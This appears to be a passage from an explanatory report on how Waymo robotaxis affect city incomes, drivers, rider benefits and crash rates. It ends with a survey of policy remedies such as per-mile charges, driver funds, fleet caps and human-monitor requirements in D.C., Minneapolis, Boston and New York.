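Riders who pay more for Waymo think it is worth more. Economists measure the benefit to riders as consumer surplus, which is the most a rider would pay for a ride minus its price.

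The best-known estimate for ride-hailing dates from 2016. Cohen and colleagues estimated how much people would have paid for UberX from how riders responded to surge pricing, the higher fares Uber charges at busy times. According to Hall's review, they found $1.60 of surplus for every dollar spent, or about $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015.

By that estimate, the average $20 UberX ride was worth $52 to the passenger. The extra $32 was a real benefit, but it wasn't money the passenger could spend at a local restaurant or barber. The estimate also compares having UberX with not having it, so a robotaxi that replaces an Uber adds only the difference in value between the two rides.

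Local income leaves out some of the benefits to riders. According to Waymo, Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas said its arrival in Houston would give blind riders more independence and let them bring guide dogs with confidence. That could be worth far more to a blind passenger than the fare, even if the whole fare left Texas.

A price cut is different because it leaves cash in the rider's pocket, and part of what the rider then spends becomes local income.

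### Visitors to San Francisco

Tourists could bring money into a city from outside. Waymo says that visitors' rides in San Francisco led to nearly $40 million in "additional economic activity" for the Bay Area, an estimate from AECOM's tourism study.

The $40 million is output, which adds up sales throughout the supply chain. If a restaurant buys $10 of fish and serves it for $40, output includes both the fish and the meal. The study's figure for workers' income is $16.0 million, including the effects of re-spending.

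Even most of the $16 million probably doesn't depend on Waymo. The study counts what visitors spent at places they wouldn't otherwise have visited, plus what they paid for all their Waymo rides, although most visitors could have taken an Uber instead.

AECOM had no survey of how Waymo's Bay Area riders would otherwise have traveled. It used one from Uber, in which about 16% of trips depended on the availability of ride-hailing, and assumed that 15% of visitors' Waymo trips were new. But the Uber survey measured how many trips depended on ride-hailing as a whole, and San Francisco would still have Uber and Lyft if Waymo left. The share of trips that depend on Waymo should therefore be well below 15%.

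The restaurant and shop spending isn't entirely new either. A family that takes a Waymo to dinner near the Ferry Building would probably have had dinner somewhere else in the Bay Area otherwise. AECOM left out hotel taxes because Waymo rides don't directly lead to hotel stays. If visitors stay the same number of nights, they would spend most of their food budget in the region anyway.

The study also estimates what would happen if Waymo provided as many rides as Uber and Lyft combined in its permitted part of the Bay Area. Waymo puts the result at 4,402 jobs and $603 million in output from visitors alone. These figures apparently don't subtract what drivers would lose.

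Some people visit San Francisco partly to ride in a driverless car, and their spending is a gain for the city. The study doesn't count them separately. The attraction should weaken as Waymo opens in more of the cities these visitors come from.

### What safer driving is worth locally

Waymo's strongest benefit may be safety. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. Waymo compared their crashes with those expected of an average human driver over the same distance.

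| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

That amounts to 841 fewer crashes with injuries, including 55 fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records, and Waymo adjusted them for the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for all injury crashes to account for unreported crashes.

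Ordinary measurement problems can't explain a difference this large. But the human benchmarks exclude freeways, so the comparison doesn't address the concerns that led California to ban Waymo from its freeways in November. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmarks also describe drivers in general, and full-time Uber drivers may be safer or more tired than average.

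California's data also show improvement. According to Hubbard, Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though it drove 18% more miles. The state counts any contact as a collision, however minor.

Waymo's California cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride that quarter, including empty miles. At the five-area crash rates, that means about 25 fewer injury crashes per million rides if human drivers would have covered the same distance. If human drivers needed only 6.5 miles per ride, the reduction would be about 19. A robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a night at home adds a small crash risk, since it doesn't replace a trip by a human driver.

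Residents keep some of the savings from fewer crashes. They miss less work and pay fewer medical bills, and the city spends less on sending police and ambulances. Much of the rest goes to Waymo and to insurers, which are mostly based elsewhere. Hospitals and body shops lose business, so preventing a crash can even reduce local income, but that isn't a reason to oppose safer cars.

Suppose each prevented crash left residents $20,000 better off in cash, after subtracting what local businesses lose. Preventing crashes would then add about 50 cents of local income per robotaxi ride. The human benefit of avoiding an injury would be far larger. The estimates below leave safety out because no source gives the local share of the benefit.

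### Adding up a robotaxi ride

The net effect of an average robotaxi ride on local income, before re-spending, is

L + T + R − s(D + U − A) − (1 − s)V.

L is local pay and purchases from running the robotaxi, T is local tax on the ride, and R is local income from what riders save. The share of robotaxi rides that replace human-driven ones is s. For each replaced ride, D is the driver's net income, U is other local income and tax from the ride, and A is what the driver earns instead. V is the local income lost when riders cut other spending to pay for a new ride.

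The two cases below use the middle estimates from earlier sections for L, D, U and s. A human-driven ride costs $20, and the driver nets about $8. Both kinds of ride carry an assumed 50 cents in local tax, which brings U to about $1.20. As in the earlier re-spending example, 40% of what residents spend on other things becomes local income.

The city loses in the case where a robotaxi ride costs $22, roughly in line with Waymo's present premium over Uber, and drivers replace a third of their lost income. It gains in the case where a ride costs $14 and drivers replace 90% of that income.

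| Per robotaxi ride | City loses | City gains |
|---|---|---|
| Local pay and purchases, L | $2.70 | $2.70 |
| Local tax, T | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Local income from riders' savings, R | −$0.48 | $1.44 |
| Replaced rides, s(D + U − A) | −$3.92 | −$1.20 |
| New rides, (1 − s)V | −$3.52 | −$2.24 |
| **Net local income** | **−$4.72** | **+$1.20** |

R is negative in the first case because 60% of rides are replacements, and riders pay $2 more for each of those. That leaves riders with an average of $1.20 less to spend per robotaxi ride, which costs the city 48 cents. Re-spending would make both results about 50% larger without changing their signs.

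Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| One change | Losing case becomes | Gaining case becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis replace 30% instead of 60% | −$5.16 | −$0.60 |
| Robotaxis replace 90% instead of 60% | −$4.28 | +$3.00 |
| Drivers do as well or badly as in the other case | −$2.00 | −$1.52 |
| Robotaxi fare is the same as in the other case | −$1.52 | −$2.00 |
| L is at its low estimate, $1.30 | −$6.12 | −$0.20 |
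| L is at its high estimate, $4.60 | −$2.82 | +$3.10 |

The losing case becomes a gain for the city only if rides get cheaper and drivers also find good alternative work. At a $14 fare, drivers would have to replace about 65% of their lost income for the city to break even. At a $20 fare, the city would lose a little even if they replaced all of it.

A city gains more from robotaxi rides that replace human-driven ones than from new rides if the displaced drivers find other work that pays nearly as well. A replaced ride saves the rider $6 and frees the driver to do that work. A new ride takes no fare from a driver, but in the gaining case it takes $5.60 of local income from other businesses and returns $3.20.

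This depends on what riders give up. Someone who leaves the car at home buys less gas, and little of that money would have stayed in the city. Someone who takes a robotaxi to a neighborhood restaurant instead of shopping online may raise local income. If new rides took no spending away from local businesses, V would be zero, the losing case would improve to −$1.20, and the gaining case would rise to +$3.44.

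Waymo's current fares in the Bay Area are much closer to the losing case. Obi's studies didn't cover Waymo's fares in other cities, and L may be much higher where the service has just opened.

Lower fares might not bring the whole gain if they come with less local work. If each ride involved half as much depot work, L would be about $1.60, and the city in the gaining case would be only about 10 cents better off per ride, even with a $14 fare and most drivers back in work.

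## Fees, caps and funds meant to protect drivers and cities

A city that expects to lose income from robotaxis can tax the rides, help the drivers, or try to slow the cars' spread. Most proposals address only one or two of the five premises.

| Remedy | Main backers | Who would pay | Premise it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per ride or per mile | Atlanta's drivers' union, a D.C. councilmember | Robotaxi companies and their riders | Third: little of the fare stays local |
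| Fund for displaced drivers | The same, and in principle Waymo and Uber | Robotaxi companies, directly or through charges | Fourth: drivers can't earn as much elsewhere |
| Fleet cap or airport ban | Atlanta's drivers' union | Riders, through longer waits or higher fares | Second: robotaxis replace human-driven rides |
| Human in every robotaxi | Teamsters, some Boston and Minneapolis councilors | Robotaxi companies and their riders | Second and third |
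| Hybrid network | Uber, Lyft | Robotaxi companies, through platform fees | Second |
| Open entry for competitors | Some legal scholars | Drivers who lose fares, and Waymo | Fifth: riders save too little |

### The bill that failed in Washington, D.C.

Charles Allen, who chairs the D.C. Council's transportation committee, tried to combine several of these remedies in a 2026 bill. It would have legalized driverless taxis but capped each operator at 200 cars, barred paid rides until 2028, and imposed a charge of 15 cents a mile. Half of the mileage revenue would have gone to public transit and half to retraining ride-hailing and taxi drivers, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

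Unions opposed the bill anyway. In a press release, they said it would let Silicon Valley "profit off money that would otherwise strengthen the District's economy", according to Axios' *Waymo says it'll hire hundreds in D.C. if robotaxis are approved* (2026). Waymo responded that it would hire hundreds of people in D.C. if robotaxis were approved, and said it had committed tens of millions of dollars to local service centers.

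At a hearing in July, the companies objected to the mileage charge, the cap and the delay, according to Fischer and Reinstein's *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (2026). Fischer and Reinstein's law firm, Holland & Knight, employs one of Waymo's D.C. lobbyists, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Waymo seemed to mind the cap more than the charge. Matt Walsh, its head of public policy in the east, said the company supported the goal of funding programs for displaced workers, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026).

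Allen's revised bill in November halved the charge to 7.5 cents and replaced a $5 million permit fee with a fee of $750 per car. It would also have limited the whole city to 800 robotaxis and given ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Collective bargaining could have raised the local share of an Uber fare, but higher driver pay would have made it harder for Uber to compete with robotaxis on price. The committee killed the bill on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

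The revised bill offered drivers very little money. Waymo's California cars drive about 8.2 miles per ride, including empty miles, so the bill's charge of 7.5 cents a mile would have come to about 62 cents a ride. If 800 cars each gave 24 rides a day, the charge would have raised a little over $4 million a year. A quarter of that, about $1 million a year, would have gone to retraining drivers for the first three years only.

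Those 800 cars could do the work of about 2,000 full-time drivers. If 60% of their rides replaced human-driven ones, about 1,200 full-time driving jobs would be lost, and the retraining money would come to about $900 a year for each. The bill also limited the training to jobs in the robotaxi industry. At 0.35 depot workers per car, there would be about 280 such jobs.

### Charges per ride

The drivers' union in Atlanta, whose members report lower pay since Waymo arrived, wants the city to charge a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride. The money would pay for training, grants and other help for displaced drivers.

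Waymo gave about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026. A charge of $1 a ride would have raised about $1.5 million that month if ridership had held, or about $1.4 million if the charge had put off 7% of riders.

Drivers' losses could be much larger. On the middle estimates, a driver loses $8.40 in net earnings when a robotaxi replaces a ride, and 60% of robotaxi rides are replacements. The average loss is therefore about $5 per robotaxi ride, or $7.7 million for California in September. A charge of $1 per ride would cover a fifth of that. But if drivers made up 90% of their lost earnings in other work, the loss would be about 50 cents per robotaxi ride, and the charge would raise twice that amount.

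A company can pass a charge on to its customers. If Waymo raised its fares by the full $1, riders would pay the charge, and the money would mostly move from some residents to others. If Waymo kept its fares the same, the $1 would come out of its revenue and the city would gain it.

In the short run, Waymo would probably absorb most of the charge. Truslow and Higgins point out that a robotaxi company has a fixed number of cars and needs to keep them busy. The fare that fills those cars is the same with or without the charge, and passengers can switch to Uber if Waymo raises its fares. Over several years, though, Waymo could send new cars to cities without a charge, which would leave fewer cars in Atlanta and push fares up there.

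Even if Waymo absorbed all of a $1 charge, the local income from a $20 robotaxi ride would rise only from about $2.70 to $3.70, compared with $8.70 from a human-driven ride. A charge large enough to close the gap would probably end the service.

San Francisco voters approved a tax on ride-hailing in 2019. The city takes 3.25% of the fare on a solo ride that starts there, or 65 cents on a $20 ride. The tax covers robotaxis as well as Uber and Lyft, so it doesn't favor human drivers. The revenue goes to transit and street safety rather than to people who lose work.

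One advantage of a charge per mile over a charge per ride is that it also applies to empty cars. Allen wanted to discourage companies from running robotaxis without passengers, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026). In California, nearly half of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a rider. Business and community groups in Washington preferred a charge per ride, which would have cost Waymo nothing for miles without a rider.

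Airport fees are a better way to bring in outside money because many of the passengers are visitors. When Waymo was still seeking permission to map the roads at San Francisco's airport, Mission Local reported that the airport collected $5.50 for each ride-hailing vehicle, or about $50 million a year. The airport loses no fee revenue if a robotaxi pays the same fee as the Uber it replaces.

However, the money doesn't necessarily go to people who live nearby. The airport belongs to San Francisco but lies in San Mateo County, which gets none of the vehicle fee. County Supervisor David Canepa told Mission Local that the county would get "nothing much" from Waymo's expansion to the airport.

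### Money for displaced drivers

In a report on Atlanta, Axios mentioned Waymo's offer of a $20 million fund for displaced drivers, but did not say where the fund would apply, when it would start or who would qualify. The offer may not have been meant for Atlanta.

Without those terms, $20 million is hard to judge. If Waymo gives about 600,000 rides a week nationally, drivers would lose about $3 million a week in net earnings on the middle estimates, and the fund would cover less than seven weeks of losses. If drivers replaced 90% of those earnings, the fund would last more than a year. It would last much longer if it covered only one city.

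In *Partnering with TechForce to support the workforce behind fully autonomous ride-hailing* (2026), Waymo promised to pay for 28 scholarships for students and working technicians. Washington alone has about 35,000 gig workers, so 28 scholarships spread across the country can't do much for displaced drivers.

New York turned down a larger offer in 2018, when Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, Via, offered $100 million to struggling taxi drivers while the city council was considering limits on ride-hailing cars. A council spokesperson said the companies were welcome to compensate drivers without a "quid pro quo", according to Fortune (2018). Lyft replied that the city was putting wealthy medallion owners ahead of drivers who needed help. The dispute is a reason to prefer a charge that a city controls, because a company can withdraw a voluntary offer in response to regulation.

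Any fund would also have to define who counts as a displaced driver. Turnover is so high that dividing the money equally among everyone who had ever driven would give each person very little. Requiring a record of regular driving would make more sense, since full-time drivers have the most to lose.

Retraining suits some of these drivers better than others. A weekend driver who already has another job may not need a new occupation. Someone who still owes money on a car bought for ride-hailing may need cash before retraining.

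### Caps, airport bans and human monitors

The Atlanta union also wants a limit on the number of robotaxis and a ban on airport pickups, because the airport is a reliable source of rides for its members. These measures protect drivers' work directly, so nobody has to decide afterward who deserves compensation. They disadvantage passengers who would have preferred a robotaxi, and any who wait longer or pay more as a result.

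Some evidence suggests that limits help drivers. When Uber arrived, established taxi drivers lost less in cities that had capped the number of taxis. But those caps applied to the drivers' own industry, whereas a robotaxi cap would restrict their competitor.

A cap could also benefit Waymo. If more people want robotaxis than 200 cars can serve, Waymo can charge higher fares and keep the extra profit, as New York's medallion owners once did. A city can recover some of that profit by auctioning permits, but D.C.'s revised bill would have charged just $750 per car.

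Requiring a human monitor in every robotaxi would come close to banning the service. If a car gives 24 rides in 16 hours and the monitor earns $16 an hour, the monitor would add about $10.70 to the cost of each ride, roughly twice the $5.22 that Live in the Future estimated for running the car. Most of that wage would become local income, but riders would lose any chance of the low fares automation is supposed to bring.

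The Minneapolis City Council passed such a requirement in the fall of 2026. Supporters said it would protect thousands of jobs, while Mayor Jacob Frey called it a back-door ban and vetoed it. On October 15, seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). The bill's backers promised to try again. The same week, St. Paul's council told its planning commission to study robotaxis and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections.

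Boston's proposed ordinance would ban robotaxis until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs and set up permits. An advisory committee with seats for the Teamsters and the App Drivers Union would then recommend whether to allow them, according to Reason (2025). Even if the study found no harm to drivers and the committee recommended approval, each car would still need a human operator.

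Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher called the Boston proposal a ban "based entirely on vibes", according to The Daily Upside. The councilor in charge of the proposal said in October 2025 that it needed more work before a vote, Claims Journal (2025) reported. News coverage since then shows no final vote.

New York State still requires a human behind the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run driverless services outside New York City, but withdrew the plan on February 19, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance had objected even to a small trial. Its director, Bhairavi Desai, told Newsday that a trial would have "tremendous consequences into the future".

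Two Bronx lawmakers have proposed a bill to block robotaxis. One of them, Senator Luis Sepulveda, told Streetsblog that he would consider an arrangement to train drivers who lose work but couldn't otherwise support the technology. Legislation to allow robotaxis in New York was still stalled in May.

### Why many cities can't act

Boston and Minneapolis can debate these rules because their states haven't settled the question. In California, state agencies license the cars and approve paid rides, and mayors have no such power over Waymo. The Department of Motor Vehicles used its power in November when it ordered Waymo off freeways, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported.

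San Diego's regional transit board opposed the service, but Waymo still got its final approval in August 2026 (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*) and opened to riders within weeks. A 2024 bill would have let California cities regulate robotaxis themselves. A Teamsters leader backed it on safety grounds, according to Public News Service (2024), but it didn't become law.

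Georgia law broadly permits driverless cars, so Atlanta's council can't adopt everything the drivers' union wants. The city may find it easier to change fees and rules at its airport than to limit the number of driverless cars citywide.

Other states have considered limiting cities' power over driverless cars. A Virginia bill would have stopped local governments from banning them, according to Axios' *Waymo could expand to Virginia under new driverless car bill* (2026). An Oregon bill would have done the same and also prohibited taxes that applied only to robotaxis, according to BikePortland's *A showdown looms over robotaxis on Portland streets* (2026). Portland could still have charged robotaxis a fee, because it already charges one for Uber and Lyft rides. Legislation in both states had stalled by May.

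One reasonable argument for statewide rules is that a company can't easily run one service under different safety requirements in every suburb. Another is that a city may ban robotaxis mainly to protect local drivers, even though the ban hurts riders. But the state doesn't bear the same losses as the city. If fare money moves from Atlanta to another part of Georgia, Atlanta loses income that the state keeps. A state could set the safety rules and still let cities tax the rides.

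### Uber's case for a hybrid network

Uber wants a long transition in which drivers and robotaxis share its app. Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) describes a policy paper in which the company admits that some drivers will lose work. Uber argues that robotaxis usually operate in dense areas, so a network that keeps human drivers can serve people everywhere else.

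Truslow and Higgins, whose research Lyft funded, similarly argue that networks combining robotaxis and human drivers could last, and that policymakers should "actively work to preserve" them. They compare robotaxis to cash machines and self-checkout lanes, which still operate alongside human tellers and clerks.

Uber has a commercial interest in this idea. It has up to $10 billion at stake in driverless cars and more than two dozen partnerships with their developers. When Waymo moves to its own app in Austin and Atlanta in 2028, Uber will no longer connect riders with Waymo's cars there. If a city required robotaxis to join a hybrid network, Uber could keep collecting a fee on their rides, and that fee would go to San Francisco, where Uber is based.

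Putting drivers and robotaxis on the same app doesn't guarantee drivers a share of the work, either. The model by Castro, Gao and Martin suggests that a platform with its own robotaxis would give the best rides to those cars first. A city that wanted hybrid networks to protect drivers would need rules on how the app divides rides, or at least regular data on who gets them. Uber's proposal would be more convincing if it included a minimum share of rides or income for drivers.

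### Open entry or a slower rollout

*Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the Southern California Law Review, argues for letting any qualified company compete. It warns that one company could dominate a city's transportation because large fleets have lower costs and attract more riders. To prevent this, it proposes "one-stop access", which would let riders reach competing networks in one place, and a ban on contracts that lock customers in. One-stop access would give riders some of the convenience of a hybrid network without leaving Uber in control of it.

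The article still supports regulating the harms that robotaxis cause other people. It discusses a tax on miles driven, congestion charges and limits on the use of data from the cars' sensors. It also warns against rules that push riders toward other kinds of travel for no good reason. By that standard, a congestion charge on robotaxis alone is hard to justify, because an Uber takes up just as much road.

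Open entry mainly addresses the fifth premise, that riders don't save enough. If competition cut the fare from $22 to $14, the city's loss in the earlier calculation would fall from $4.72 a ride to $1.52. The remaining loss comes largely from drivers who can't find work that pays as well. The article's plan focuses on riders, streets and competition, so a city that adopted it would need a separate policy for drivers.

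Unions would rather slow or stop robotaxis. In March 2026, drivers, Teamsters, firefighters and city workers rallied in San Francisco to demand that Waymo's cars come off the road until the company dealt with safety concerns, according to SEIU 1021, a union that took part. The rally followed a shutdown of Waymo's service during storms the previous December.

Delay can help drivers even if robotaxis eventually arrive. With a slower rollout, more of the decline in driver numbers could come from fewer people signing up. Full-time drivers would have longer to pay off their cars and look for other work. Unions also gain bargaining power while a company waits for permission. Allen's bill initially offered only retraining money and added a right to organize within about six months, but it failed and the unions got neither.

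The main harm from delay is probably injuries. Suppose Washington had 800 robotaxis, each giving 24 rides a day, and 60% of those rides replaced human-driven ones. At the crash rates reported for Waymo's five largest areas, a year's delay would mean roughly 65 more crashes with injuries. The number would be higher if some of the other rides replaced trips in private cars, and lower if D.C.'s professional drivers are safer than average.

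Some disabled riders would also have to wait for better service. Kelly Mack, who requests wheelchair-accessible rides in Washington, expects most drivers to cancel, and some drivers have refused Claire Stanley's guide dog, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* A robotaxi has no driver to refuse the dog, but it wouldn't help Mack much if her wheelchair didn't fit. Disability advocates were divided over the D.C. bill partly for that reason. The revised version would have required 20% of each fleet to be wheelchair-accessible by 2034.

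A cap that rises on a fixed schedule would avoid some of the drawbacks of both approaches. Drivers would know how quickly competition was coming, and companies would know when they could add cars. Allen's first bill was closer to this than his revised one, because it let the city's transportation department raise the limit after approving a company's expansion plan. The revised bill would have required a new law for every increase.
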